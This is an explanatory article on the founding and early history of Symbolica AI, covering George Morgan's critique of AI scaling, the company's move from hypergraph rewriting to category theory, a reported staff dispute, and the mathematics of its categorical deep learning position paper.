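# Symbolica AI: Its Founding by George Morgan and Its Early History

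## George Morgan, Tesla and the case against relying on scale

Symbolica AI is an artificial intelligence company that George Morgan founded in 2022, after four years at the carmaker Tesla. It designs AI systems with the help of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them and the ways those maps combine. Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic*, the company's description of itself, gives the aim as "structured reasoning", meaning that a system should draw its conclusions by rules built into its design. Morgan started the company because he thought the AI industry relied too much on making one kind of model bigger. (A computer algebra library also called Symbolica has nothing to do with it.)

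### Networks, architectures and scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure the error in its outputs, called the loss, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training does not change the network's architecture, the design chosen beforehand that determines how the parameters act on the input and therefore which kinds of function the network can learn easily. For example, if designers make an image network apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, the network does not have to learn separately to recognize a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner.

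The transformer is the architecture behind ChatGPT and the other large language models that Symbolica set out to replace. It splits text into short pieces and lets each piece draw on information from other pieces, in proportions that depend on the text itself. Most such models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Albergotti (2024), in *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman’s approach to AI*, wrote that transformers were important because they kept improving as engineers enlarged them, while older networks stopped improving once they reached a certain size. Scaling makes use of this by giving a model more parameters, data and computing power (or "compute") instead of a new design.

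In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules and logical relations between concepts, such as that every cat is a mammal, and the computer applies them. According to Scientific American, symbolic systems were an early front-runner until neural networks vastly outpaced them in the early 2010s. A rule-based program is dependable within its rules, but someone has to write them. Neural networks instead learn patterns from data, with no guarantee that those patterns are the right ones. Symbolica wants to build a system that learns but is as dependable as a rule-based program.

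### Morgan's account of Tesla

The account of Morgan's break with Tesla comes from Morgan himself, most fully in Goldman (2024), *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*. He started at Tesla as an intern and became a senior engineer on Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. He said he watched Elon Musk, the chief executive, and Andrej Karpathy, the head of AI, try to improve the self-driving system with bigger models, more data and more compute. They "cranked the scale knob", but full self-driving still did not arrive. Morgan began to suspect that the architecture needed more careful design. He recalled disagreeing with Karpathy to a "point of great personal contention", and he left in 2022 because neither man listened to his warning that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not "scale to infinity and solve all problems".

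Goldman's article includes no response from Musk, Karpathy or Tesla. The mathematician John Baez retold the story the next day in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (Baez, 2024), but he follows Goldman's wording closely and adds no independent account. Morgan was also speaking two years after the event, as a founder presenting his company to the public, and some of his argument seems to date from after the quarrel. His complaint about models that merely predict the next word fits ChatGPT, which came out after he had left Tesla, better than it fits Autopilot, whose networks worked mainly on camera images.

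Morgan's description of the results in 2022 does hold up. Fortune (2022) compared the cars' behaviour on city streets to that of a 16-year-old with a learner's permit, and quoted Tesla's own warning that the software might do the "wrong thing at the worst time". Karpathy resigned that July, days after Tesla laid off some 200 people on his team who, according to Fortune, handled a key step in training his networks. In his farewell message, which TweakTown's *Tesla's head of AI leaves the company, announces its on Twitter* reproduced, he was cheerful about the same record, writing that in five years Autopilot had "graduated from lane keeping to city streets". Morgan thought the method had stalled, but Karpathy thought it was slow and still the better bet. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Tesla's approach was more scalable than that of Waymo, Alphabet's rival robotaxi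 company, which fits more sensors to its cars.

### Four claims in one argument

Morgan's case against scale contains several claims, and different facts would settle them.

One is a forecast that the returns from scale will run out. Morgan told Albergotti that the tens of billions of dollars going into computing power rest on speculation, since nobody has proved that larger versions of the same models will be more intelligent. A flattening curve of loss against compute would support him, as would a finding that lower loss had stopped bringing new abilities. The phrase about scaling "to infinity" doesn't help here, because a method can fall well short of infinity and still scale far enough. An anonymous commenter under Baez's post objected that nothing in the real world scales to infinity.

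Bruno Gavranović, a research lead at Symbolica, made a more testable claim in reply in the same thread. Researchers already study sample complexity, the number of examples an architecture needs to learn a task. As he reads that work, transformers can learn certain symmetries from data, so that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. He says they fail on recursive tasks, where solving a problem means solving smaller versions of it. If he is right, the value of extra data depends heavily on the kind of task, and an average over many tasks could hide those where more data helps very little.

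Cost is a separate matter, because a method can keep improving and still become too expensive to pursue. Morgan himself mostly promised that Symbolica's models would need far less compute. One of his investors, Christopher Kauffman of General Catalyst, made the sharper complaint that the industry was already contending with the cost of scaling transformers. Tong quoted him for Reuters in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*. *Achieving AGI Intelligently*, an essay by a researcher who grants that scaling has driven unprecedented gains, argues that the method is robust but inefficient and will eventually be limited by energy and data. The relevant evidence is how the price of reaching a fixed level of ability changes from year to year, and whether customers pay enough to cover it.

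Morgan also held that predicting the next word does not amount to reasoning. He told Goldman that transformers were a technical marvel but "not really that good at reasoning". Hard problems whose solutions do not appear in the training text would test this, especially in a field where a machine can check every step. However, the claim does not separate the architecture from the training method. A company can train a transformer on something other than next-word prediction, and if reasoning then appears, the architecture was not the problem.

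Morgan's best-known claim compares AI development to alchemy. He told Goldman that AI companies fill a cauldron with ingredients, throw in a frog and stir, without knowing how the result works. He told VentureBeat that drug discovery is different, because chemists can reason about receptors and molecules, so nobody who wanted to invent Tylenol would mix things at random. Tylenol is a poor example, since nineteenth-century chemists and doctors came upon paracetamol, the drug in it, largely by trial and accident, and pharmacologists still argue about how it relieves pain. But his complaint is serious, because engineers have no theory for predicting what a given architecture will do before they train it, and they have trouble reading what it has learned afterwards. Successful forecasts of a model's behaviour, or tools that reliably explain a finished model, would count against Morgan.

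### The replies of Sutton and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its results), had published the standard reply before Morgan left Tesla. In his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while and pleased them. Then progress levelled off, and the hand-built systems were overtaken by general methods of search and learning that could use ever more computing power. On this view, a company that designs structure into its models should expect good early results on small problems, then lose to those general methods.

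Sutton's essay applies to Symbolica only in part. He argues mainly against building in human knowledge of a particular subject, such as chess strategy or the shape of vowels, and he acknowledged that the winning vision networks kept a few general assumptions, including the repeated filter. Morgan told Albergotti that people would only describe the constraints they wanted and that AI would work out the architecture. That leaves a narrower disagreement about how much structure to fix in advance, and Sutton, who generalises from past cases, does not say how much.

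Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took a different view in a 2023 podcast that Albergotti quoted beside Morgan's remarks. He thought it more useful to ask how much effort and expense an architecture requires than whether the transformer is "enough", and said some modification might well turn out cheaper to run. If Sutskever is right, a successful Symbolica would save its customers money, but transformers would eventually achieve the same results at a higher price. Morgan needs to show that there are tasks transformers cannot learn at any realistic scale, so Gavranović's point about recursion matters more to the company's case than the points about frogs.

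### The argument against events since 2022

Tesla moved further from explicit rules rather than adopting the kind of design Morgan wanted. Version 12 of its self-driving software reached customers in early 2024. The release notes described a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city-street driving. The product improved. Guessing Headlights' *Elon Musk Not Pleased with Former AI Chief’s ‘Balanced’ Tesla vs. Waymo* reports that Karpathy called both Tesla's and Waymo's rides "perfect drives" and compared Tesla's to a magnetic levitation train.

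Full autonomy came more slowly. In June 2025, Electrek reported Karpathy's warning in *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025). That October, according to Electrek (2025), safety monitors still rode in Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, and Musk was promising to remove them and give ordinary owners unsupervised driving by the end of the year. He had been calling autonomy imminent for six years. Morgan was right that scale would not deliver autonomy quickly, but if he thought the approach had stopped producing improvements, he was wrong. Tesla never built a different architecture for comparison, so its experience doesn't show whether one would have done better.

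Mathematics is a harder test for his view of reasoning. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results that its models had produced, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a range of optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years (and is married to Aaronson), compared the text to the writing of someone on psychedelics, full of references to earlier work with no explanation of why they help. She also found a completely new construction in it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks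 proofs step by step. In the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) makes fun of a 2021 phrase for language models as machines that only string likely words together.

After this, nobody can sensibly maintain that the successors of the models Morgan criticised are "not really that good at reasoning". He may still be right that next-word prediction alone was insufficient, but this does little to help his case, because the remedy that worked was further training. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, these systems learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things.

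Defenders of symbolic methods can also point to Lean, a symbolic system that makes a proof of 17.4 million lines trustworthy even though no person could read it. Vaishak Belle and Gary Marcus, who argue against the idea that scaling is all AI needs, favour combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises a 2026 talk in which Marcus said that the large companies had quietly begun to do this. Scientific American describes a membership survey in which most of the AI researchers also expected neural networks to need a lot of symbolic AI. Lean's rules, however, are outside the network and check its finished work, whereas Morgan proposed building rules into the architecture. Successes with external checking weaken the case for his approach.

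The alchemy complaint has held up best. On the evening before the Riemann news, a dinner companion asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he would only advise not being sure of such things any more. The companies are also uneasy about how little they understand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to the strength of their models and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has caught up. Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, is good enough to forecast the model's general strength at the end of that stage. This loss does not predict which theorems the model will prove.

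Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of a much-cited 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded to Pachocki in that article by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The loss of both companies' models has kept falling, so pretraining still brings improvements. But Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, or better methods of every kind. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

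Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, show how far method and scale can diverge. The table lists four OpenAI models with their pretraining loss (lower is better) and their score on an index of overall capability (higher is better).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
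| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best of the four models at predicting text, yet o3 scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but their scores differed by more than 15 points. Kaplan's main reservation about using pretraining loss to set limits is that it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

If scale were enough, gaps of that size between models with equal loss should not occur. If scale had failed, the chief scientist of a leading laboratory would hardly rank compute so high. The two findings fit together because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, and experiments consume compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which

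progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling compute while labour stays the same multiplies progress by about 1.37, doubling labour alone multiplies it by about 1.46, and doubling both doubles it. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and the compute is wasted if they have no ideas to test. The exponents are one modelling choice among several, and outsiders have little evidence to check them against. METR, an independent evaluator with unusual access to Anthropic, notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

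Morgan's suspicion that scale isn't all you need has therefore become fairly common. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have left the leading companies for similar reasons. Some blame the models' shortcomings on their architecture, others on the way companies train them. Morgan had committed his company to the view that architecture was the problem, but the largest gaps in OpenAI's figures come from training.

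## From hypergraph rewriting to category theory, 2022 to 2024

Before turning to category theory, Symbolica planned to make learning more efficient with hypergraph rewriting, which computes by repeatedly replacing one pattern of connections with another. Paul Lessard and Bruno Gavranović, two of the company's research leads, disclosed this on 11 April 2024 in a comment on Baez's post repeating Fortune's story of the company. They wrote that the approach was "eventually shown unviable".

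### How hypergraph rewriting works

A hypergraph is a graph in which a link can join any number of points instead of just two, so a single link can record that one person gives a particular thing to another. A rewriting rule consists of two small patterns of links. To apply the rule, a program finds links that match the first pattern and replaces them with the second.

Take three people, A, B and C, and a parcel, p. The link {A, p} means that A has the parcel, and the link {A, B, p} means that A has orders to pass it to B. There is one rule, in which x and y can be any two people:

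{x, p}, {x, y, p} → {y, p}

At the start A has the parcel and orders to pass it to B, and B has orders to pass it to C:

{A, p}, {A, B, p}, {B, C, p}

In the first step the rule matches the first two links, with A as x and B as y. The program deletes both and adds {B, p}:

{B, p}, {B, C, p}

In the second step the rule matches again, now with B as x and C as y:

{C, p}

Nothing matches any more, so the program stops, having worked out that C ends up with the parcel.

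The same rule would apply to a chain of a thousand orders as exactly as it applies to a chain of two. Gavranović (2024) told other category theorists on an online forum that a transformer could manage "perhaps 20 steps" of this sort of recursive task before it broke down.

In the example, though, a person wrote the rule, which a learning system would have to find for itself. Suppose the system sees only the hypergraph before and after the first step. It could replace the names A and B with variables and arrive at the right rule, and a single example would then have taught it about chains of every length. But the same example also fits a rule under which the parcel can only go to B, so the system needs a way to choose between the two rules. It also can't improve a rule by small adjustments, as engineers do with a network's parameters, because a rule either matches or doesn't. There can also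 be several matches at once. If A has orders to pass the parcel to B and also to C, the result depends on which one the program carries out first.

Any of these difficulties could have ended the plan, but this is a guess. Symbolica does not appear to have published a description of its version, and Lessard and Gavranović gave it only two sentences, without saying what test it failed. Their phrase about using rewriting to learn "more efficiently" has at least two readings. The company might have wanted to learn rewriting rules from data, or to use such rules to build or train a neural network.

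The best-known advocate of hypergraph rewriting is Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the Mathematica software. *Quantum Mechanics, Observers, and the Ruliad* explains that his physics project starts from the premise that the universe is fundamentally a hypergraph and that a law of physics is a rule for rewriting it. The Wolfram Institute's *Causality, Observers & Computation* names hypergraph rewriting as the common feature of his current research in physics and the foundations of mathematics. Wolfram was an advisor to Symbolica by April 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Move over deep learning*. VentureBeat does not report when he began advising the company or on what, so his role does not establish that the plan came from him. Computer scientists have studied graph rewriting since about 1970, and Morgan could have found the idea in their work.

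The new plan was also closer to the old one than it looks, because category theory can describe hypergraph rewriting. *Jonathan Gorard* (Hosgood, 2021) gives the abstract of a talk in which one of Wolfram's collaborators treats the physics project's model as a "double-pushout rewriting system". A pushout is category theory's general way of gluing two structures together along a part they share. In the first step of the parcel example, the shared part is the points A, B and p without any links. One pushout glues the two old links onto those points, which gives the hypergraph before the step, and the other glues on the new link {B, p}, which gives the hypergraph after it. Someone who had spent a year on hypergraph rewriting would therefore have met some category theory already. Symbolica would now use it differently, to specify what structure its neural networks had to respect, while training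 those networks more or less as others do.

### What the seed money was for

Goldman does not mention hypergraphs. She writes that Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, gave Morgan $2 million in 2023 to prove that category theory could bring reasoning to AI models. "He delivered that, very credibly," Khosla told her, so he told Morgan to hire the best people in the field. Lessard and Gavranović wrote two days later that the $2 million was for "the problem of symbolic reasoning" and that the company had not yet thought of approaching it through categorical deep learning, the programme it later adopted.

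Goldman writes that Khosla paid for a test of category theory, but that is her paraphrase. In the words she quotes, category theory comes up only as the reason for the next round of hiring, after Morgan had delivered, which fits either version. Khosla should know why he paid, but he told Goldman that he did not understand the mathematics in the company's paper, so he may not be a reliable source on when one technical plan replaced another.

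Lessard joined in August 2023, about three months before the change of direction, so he could have seen the hypergraph work himself, but he must have heard from others what Morgan and Khosla had agreed about the money. Gavranović was completing his doctorate until about the time of the change. Both men also had an interest in how the story was told. They wanted to show that the company had not taken up category theory on a "singular whim", and they said Gavranović's thesis laid the foundations for the new direction. Still, they had little reason to invent a failed first plan in the week their company introduced itself to the public.

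Two minor records fit their version. When Symbolica applied for a US trademark on 28 February 2023, it described its product as software for data modelling and for "generation based on patterns and trends", according to Gleanmark's *SYMBOLICA Trademark*. An undated listing from Khosla Ventures, Khosla's firm, describes the company as building a "symbolic machine learning SDK", a set of tools for programmers. Neither record mentions category theory, but neither mentions hypergraphs either, so they support the broad aim of symbolic reasoning more than the particular plan.

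Lessard and Gavranović are therefore probably right that the seed money came with a goal and that category theory came later. Goldman may still be right about the year, because their account mentions the seed round alongside the company's founding but does not date it. Her version may also be partly true of how Symbolica spent the money, since the company needed funds for the months it worked on category theory before announcing its large round. The public databases do not help, since Welcome to the Jungle's *Senior Software Engineer, Symbolica AI* lists a seed round of $8.3 million in November 2023, which matches neither account.

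### The change of direction

Lessard and Gavranović said the change began "about five months" before their comment, around November 2023. Gavranović had just finished his thesis on a category-theoretic account of deep learning, and the company turned much of its research in that direction. The staff drew up a work plan and began writing a position paper with researchers at Google DeepMind.

Lessard joined from a postdoctoral post at Macquarie University's centre for category theory in Australia, about three months before Symbolica turned to categorical deep learning. The company may already have been looking beyond its first plan in August, or it may have wanted him for that plan, since much of the mathematics overlaps.

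By the time Symbolica approached investors for the Series A it announced in April 2024, its programme had a theoretical part, categorical deep learning, and a practical part, a text model that was not autoregressive.

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one piece at a time from left to right. In mathematical terms, such a model breaks up the probability of a whole passage x₁, x₂, …, xₙ like this:

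p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation holds for any probabilities, so a model that writes from left to right can in principle produce any kind of text. In practice, the model normally cannot go back once it has chosen a piece, and in a proof or a computer program the right first line often depends on how the last one turns out. A model that isn't autoregressive might start with blanks, fill in many of them at once, and then revise its choices over several passes. Lessard and Gavranović did not say whether Symbolica's model worked like this, and they gave no test results for it.

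They said that the engineers had made their progress on this model independently, and that the company was only beginning to merge it with the category theory. When the investors committed their money, the company's most concrete piece of engineering had apparently not come from category theory, though press coverage presented the theory as the source of everything Symbolica was building.

The two researchers called both developments "key signals" to Khosla and the other investors. Lessard has since given a fuller account, crediting a group of researchers led by himself, Gavranović and John Wilmes with putting the programme together. Wilmes, a mathematician, had been an assistant professor at Brandeis University before becoming a senior machine learning researcher at Symbolica, according to The Org's *John Wilmes*. He did not sign the comment on Baez's blog or co-write the position paper,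 which suggests that he worked more on the text model, but Lessard does not say who did what.

Gavranović was fairly careful about how far the theory had got. In his thesis he had asked whether deep learning systems could be made to reason in symbolic and algebraic ways. Gavranović (2024), in *My PhD thesis is out*, wrote on 15 March that after four and a half years this was "still firmly in 'future work'", though he now saw a much clearer path to it. Less than a month later Morgan, discussing roughly the same idea, told Goldman that he was "exceedingly confident at this point that this will work".

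### Hiring category theorists

When asked on the forum what the new money was for, Gavranović said it would pay for the research programme, staff and computing power. Another member feared that technology hype would leave category theory stranded. Gavranović called this "a justified concern" and said he and some colleagues were trying hard to keep the company grounded.

Symbolica began hiring at once. Baez (2024), in *Symbolica*, shared the vacancies on the forum the day after the launch, and he listed six of them on his blog. The company wanted experts in either category theory or deep learning who had a strong interest in the other. It said in adverts such as *Principal Category Theory Scientist* that it planned to apply their work to theorem proving and to code synthesis, in which a machine writes programs. Both are sensible places to test an architecture with built-in rules, because a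 computer can check the answers.

In May the company announced Dominic Verity as its "Director of Symbolics". Verity was a professor at Macquarie, Lessard's former university, and co-author of a standard book on higher category theory. In *Category Theory / Type Theory / Machine Learning research posts at Symbolica*, Verity (2024) invited applications by 9 June for posts at an office in Shoreditch, London, and for remote posts in Australia and nearby time zones. He described the company's foundations more broadly than the April adverts had, adding type theory and functional programming to category theory. (Type theory is a branch of logic in which every expression has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and a computer can reject expressions whose types do not fit.) The company also hired Neil Ghani, who had supervised Gavranović's doctorate at the University of Strathclyde. According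 to Baez, Morgan hired Verity and Ghani at the suggestion of Gavranović and Lessard.

### Baez's account of the dispute

In February 2025 Baez returned to the subject in *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025), telling what he called a cautionary tale. He wrote that Morgan "was never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue his hypergraph approach. Morgan and the category theorists continued to disagree, and in Baez's account Morgan then fired some of them and had one summarily removed from his office. Another resigned. Baez named none of them and said nondisclosure agreements prevent them from talking publicly about what happened. He concluded that someone who raises a lot of money with your idea may then have the power to dismiss you.

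This is the only public account of the dispute, and it comes from someone outside the company. Baez does not say how he knows, but he says that many of the category theorists working on AI are his friends, so he probably heard one side more than the other. He may also have a detail of the earlier history slightly wrong. He says the position paper led Symbolica to change direction, but Lessard and Gavranović, who were there, wrote that the company changed direction first and that the paper was one of the results.

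Nobody has publicly contradicted Baez. A draft of his article appeared on the category theorists' forum that morning, about twelve hours before he published it, and the people who replied discussed other organisations. When he had repeated Fortune's version in 2024, two Symbolica researchers corrected him within about a day. This time, nobody who identified themselves as being from the company replied under his post. But people bound by nondisclosure agreements could not easily have corrected him even if he was wrong, so their silence is only weak evidence that he was right.

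Morgan does not appear to have answered Baez in public. The best public evidence of his view is from the launch, when he enthusiastically told Albergotti that category theory would be the key to models that are reliable and don't make things up. He was announcing a large investment in category theory at the time, so this is weak evidence of what he privately thought. Still, he could have wanted to continue with hypergraphs without rejecting category theory, since the two can be combined. If Baez is right, Morgan also never accepted that the first plan was unworkable. The researchers who judged it "unviable" preferred the alternative, and Morgan may have thought that the plan deserved more time.

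Symbolica did not publicly drop category theory after the dispute. Its job advert *ML Compiler Software Engineer*, online in August 2025, still described the company as a laboratory "pioneering the application of category theory". Companies often leave such descriptions unchanged for years, so Lessard's career there is better evidence. He was one of the people behind the category theory programme, and he rose from senior to principal scientist before leaving in October 2025, eight months after Baez's post about the departures.

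All three people whom Lessard credits with leading the work that won Symbolica its Series A have left the company. Lessard is now a research fellow at Monash University and a senior mathematician at the company Sirius Beta. He says Wilmes has gone to GitHub and Gavranović to the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a non-profit that applies category theory to checking AI systems. He gives no reasons for these moves, and it is unclear from them whom Morgan dismissed.

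## What the categorical deep learning paper proposed

In February 2024, two months before Symbolica's public launch, two of its researchers and four from Google DeepMind proposed a mathematical theory of neural network architectures in *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard et al., 2024). They argue that engineers describe networks in two unconnected ways. Engineers can state a constraint, for example that moving a cat across a photograph should move the network's outline of the cat by the same amount, or they can list the numerical operations that the computer performs. It is hard to tell from the operations which constraints a network obeys, and often hard to find operations that satisfy a given constraint. The paper proposes using category theory to connect the two descriptions.

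Lessard worked at Symbolica, and Gavranović listed both Symbolica and the University of Edinburgh as affiliations. Andrew Dudzik, Tamara von Glehn, João Araújo and Petar Veličković were at Google DeepMind, and Veličković was also at Cambridge. Gavranović, Lessard and Dudzik contributed equally.

Much of the mathematics came from Gavranović's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024). It opens with a section called "From alchemy to chemistry", in which he makes the same complaint as Morgan did in his remarks about frogs and cauldrons. He writes that nobody has a periodic table for neural network architectures. He treats a network as a function f(x, p) of data x and parameters p, and works out what happens to the parameters when engineers join networks together. He pays particular attention to weight tying, in which a network uses the same parameter in several places.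 He treats this as copying, so a function that needs two parameters, p and q, receives p twice.

In a short, speculative section of the thesis, Gavranović also suggests that the designs of networks that process lists and trees follow from how mathematicians define those structures. He credits the idea to a 2015 essay by the researcher Chris Olah. Elsewhere in the thesis, he asks whether a broader notion of equivariance could lead to a theory of architectures and answers, "We believe so," a view the position paper develops.

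### Equivariance

A function f is equivariant if it makes no difference whether you transform the input before applying f or transform the output afterwards:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input, g is a transformation, and g·x is the transformed input. Suppose the input is an image with a single row of four pixels and one bright spot, x = [0, 9, 0, 0]. Let g shift every pixel one place to the right, with the last pixel moving to the front. Let f subtract from each pixel the one on its left, counting the last pixel as the first one's left neighbor. This is a simple way to find edges.

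If you shift first, g·x = [0, 0, 9, 0] and f(g·x) = [0, 0, 9, −9]. If you find the edges first, f(x) = [0, 9, −9, 0] and g·f(x) = [0, 0, 9, −9]. The results are the same, as they would be for any other row of pixels.

An engineer can use the equation to work out a network's design. Gavranović and colleagues give an example with only two pixels, where a shift simply swaps them. A general linear layer has four weights (parameters that multiply the inputs):

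f(x₁, x₂) = (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂)

Swapping the pixels first gives (ax₂ + bx₁, cx₂ + dx₁). Swapping the outputs instead gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). The two results are equal for every pair of pixels only if a = d and b = c, so the layer has two weights to learn instead of four. For a row of 1,000 pixels, the same argument reduces a million weights to a thousand. The resulting layer is a convolution, the repeated filter that image networks use.

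Researchers had already derived many architectures from symmetries like this one, an approach called geometric deep learning. Veličković co-wrote its best-known exposition. However, the approach requires the transformations to form a group, so every transformation must have an inverse. A shift to the left undoes a shift to the right, but many steps in ordinary computing cannot be undone. When a route planner keeps only the shorter of two routes, the longer one cannot be recovered from the result. Putting a 3 at the front of a list also has no inverse, because an inverse would have to work on every list, and an empty list has no 3 to remove.

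### From shifts to lists

Gavranović and colleagues get round this by restating equivariance without mentioning inverses. They start with an endofunctor, which for present purposes is a recipe that turns any set X into another set. It must also turn functions between sets into functions between the new sets, in a way that respects doing one function after another. For shifts, the recipe is

M(X) = G × X

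where G is the set of shifts. An element of M(X) is a pair (g, x), meaning an image x with an instruction g attached that nobody has carried out yet.

A monad is an endofunctor with two extra operations. One attaches an instruction to do nothing, which here is a shift by zero. The other merges two instructions into one, so "shift by 2" and "shift by 3" become "shift by 5". Both must obey a few consistency rules. An algebra for the monad is a way of carrying out the instructions, turning the pair (g, x) into the shifted image g·x. A homomorphism is a function between two algebras that gives the same result whether you carry out the instruction before or after applying the function. For shifts, this is again the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x), but the general definition does not require instructions to have inverses.

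Lists need only an endofunctor. To build lists of items from a set A, the recipe is

F(X) = 1 + A × X

The 1 stands for a set with a single element, the plus sign means "either … or", and A × X is the set of pairs of an item from A and an element of X. An element of F(X) is therefore either "empty" or such a pair. An algebra for F turns each element of F(X) into an element of X, so it needs a value in X for "empty" and a way to combine an item from A with an element of X.

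Lists form one such algebra, with the empty list as the value for "empty" and "put the item at the front" as the way to combine. Numbers form another, with 0 and addition. A homomorphism f from lists to numbers has to match each rule for lists with the corresponding rule for numbers:

f(empty list) = 0

f(item h, then list t) = h + f(t)

These two equations fix the value of f on every list. For [3, 1, 4], the second equation applies three times and the first applies once:

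f([3, 1, 4]) = 3 + f([1, 4]) = 3 + (1 + f([4])) = 3 + (1 + (4 + 0)) = 8

So f can only be the function that sums a list. If the second rule were 1 + f(t), f would give the length of the list instead. Programmers call such a function a fold. The second rule has the same form as equivariance, since adding an item to the list and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then adding a number.

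Trees work the same way, with the recipe F(X) = A + X × X, because a binary tree is either a single labelled leaf or a pair of smaller trees. Gavranović and colleagues also explain that applying such a recipe repeatedly produces a monad with the same algebras. This makes shifts, lists and trees all cases of one definition.

### One cell for every item

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. It has one small network, called the cell, which combines each new item with a running summary called the state. If the cell takes the place of addition in the example, the network computes

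cell(p, 3, cell(p, 1, cell(p, 4, start)))

where p stands for the cell's parameters and "start" for the initial state. It begins with the 4, at the end of the list, and uses the same cell with the same p at every step. A list of 1,000 items therefore needs no more parameters than a list of three.

Gavranović and colleagues need more than ordinary category theory to describe this, because a cell has parameters and is usually not linear. They use a 2-category, which has objects, maps between objects, and maps between those maps. The maps between objects are functions with parameters, and a map between two such functions changes where the parameters come from, for example by copying one parameter p into two places. They prove that copying and discarding parameters follow from their general definition, which gives weight tying a mathematical justification. Their general account of how a single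 cell generates a whole network remains a conjecture, although they work out several cases individually.

This is an elegant explanation of a design that engineers had used since the 1980s and that transformers had largely replaced in language models. Gavranović acknowledged this limitation in his thesis. He wrote that in some fields category theory only describes what practitioners already know, while in others it gives them something new. He put categorical deep learning on the border because it "hasn't quite justified itself with many new insights".

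### What the guarantee leaves open

The list equations guarantee that the network applies one rule throughout. They do not guarantee that it has learned the right rule. Suppose training produces a cell that adds almost correctly, with an error of up to 0.01 each time. Summing n items takes n additions, and in the worst case all the errors have the same sign:

largest possible error = n × 0.01

The error is 0.03 for three items, which might pass unnoticed in testing, but 10 for 1,000 items. The network would still satisfy both equations exactly, using its own faulty version of addition.

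Errors can also multiply. One example in the paper is a network that generates an endless sequence from two weights, a and r:

a, ar, ar², ar³, …

If r should be 1 but training arrives at 1.01, the 1,001st number comes out about 21,000 times too large.

The designer also has to choose a suitable state. Suppose the task is to find the average of a list and the state is a single number. The lists [4] and [4, 4] both have an average of 4, but putting a 1 at the front changes the averages to 2.5 and 3. No rule that uses only the new item and the old average can give both answers. A state with two numbers, the sum and the count, solves the problem. But a state large enough to store the entire list would let the network compute anything from it at the end, so the list equations would rule out nothing. How much the structure helps therefore depends on choices the theory leaves to the designer.

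The same distinction limits how much the approach can help with interpretability. Building a law into a model determines which equations it satisfies, but people still have to find out what its weights have learned. For example, a recurrent network with 500 numbers in its state can satisfy the list equations exactly even if nobody knows what any of those numbers represents.

Gavranović and colleagues also hope to specify the kinds of argument a network may use to reach its conclusions, a goal they describe as "not merely explainable, but verifiable AI". They suggest a network that can learn only well-typed functions, so its outputs always have the right form. This would rule out some errors, but a sorting program that returns every list unchanged would still pass, since its output is a list. Another suggestion concerns fairness. Engineers can already build a network whose output never changes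 when only the recorded gender of a job applicant changes. This guarantee covers every possible applicant, not only those in a test, but the network might still infer gender from a first name or a former school without violating it.

### Does built-in structure save data?

The case for needing less data is stronger in principle. A constraint excludes functions that the network would otherwise need examples to rule out, and a cell that has learned exact addition from short lists can sum long ones without further training. But the constraint has to suit the task. A network for reading handwritten digits that treats all rotations of an image as the same cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

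The position paper reports no experiments, so it does not measure how much data a categorical design would save. In his comment on Baez's blog, Gavranović relied instead on three studies by other researchers, one on symmetry and two on recursion.

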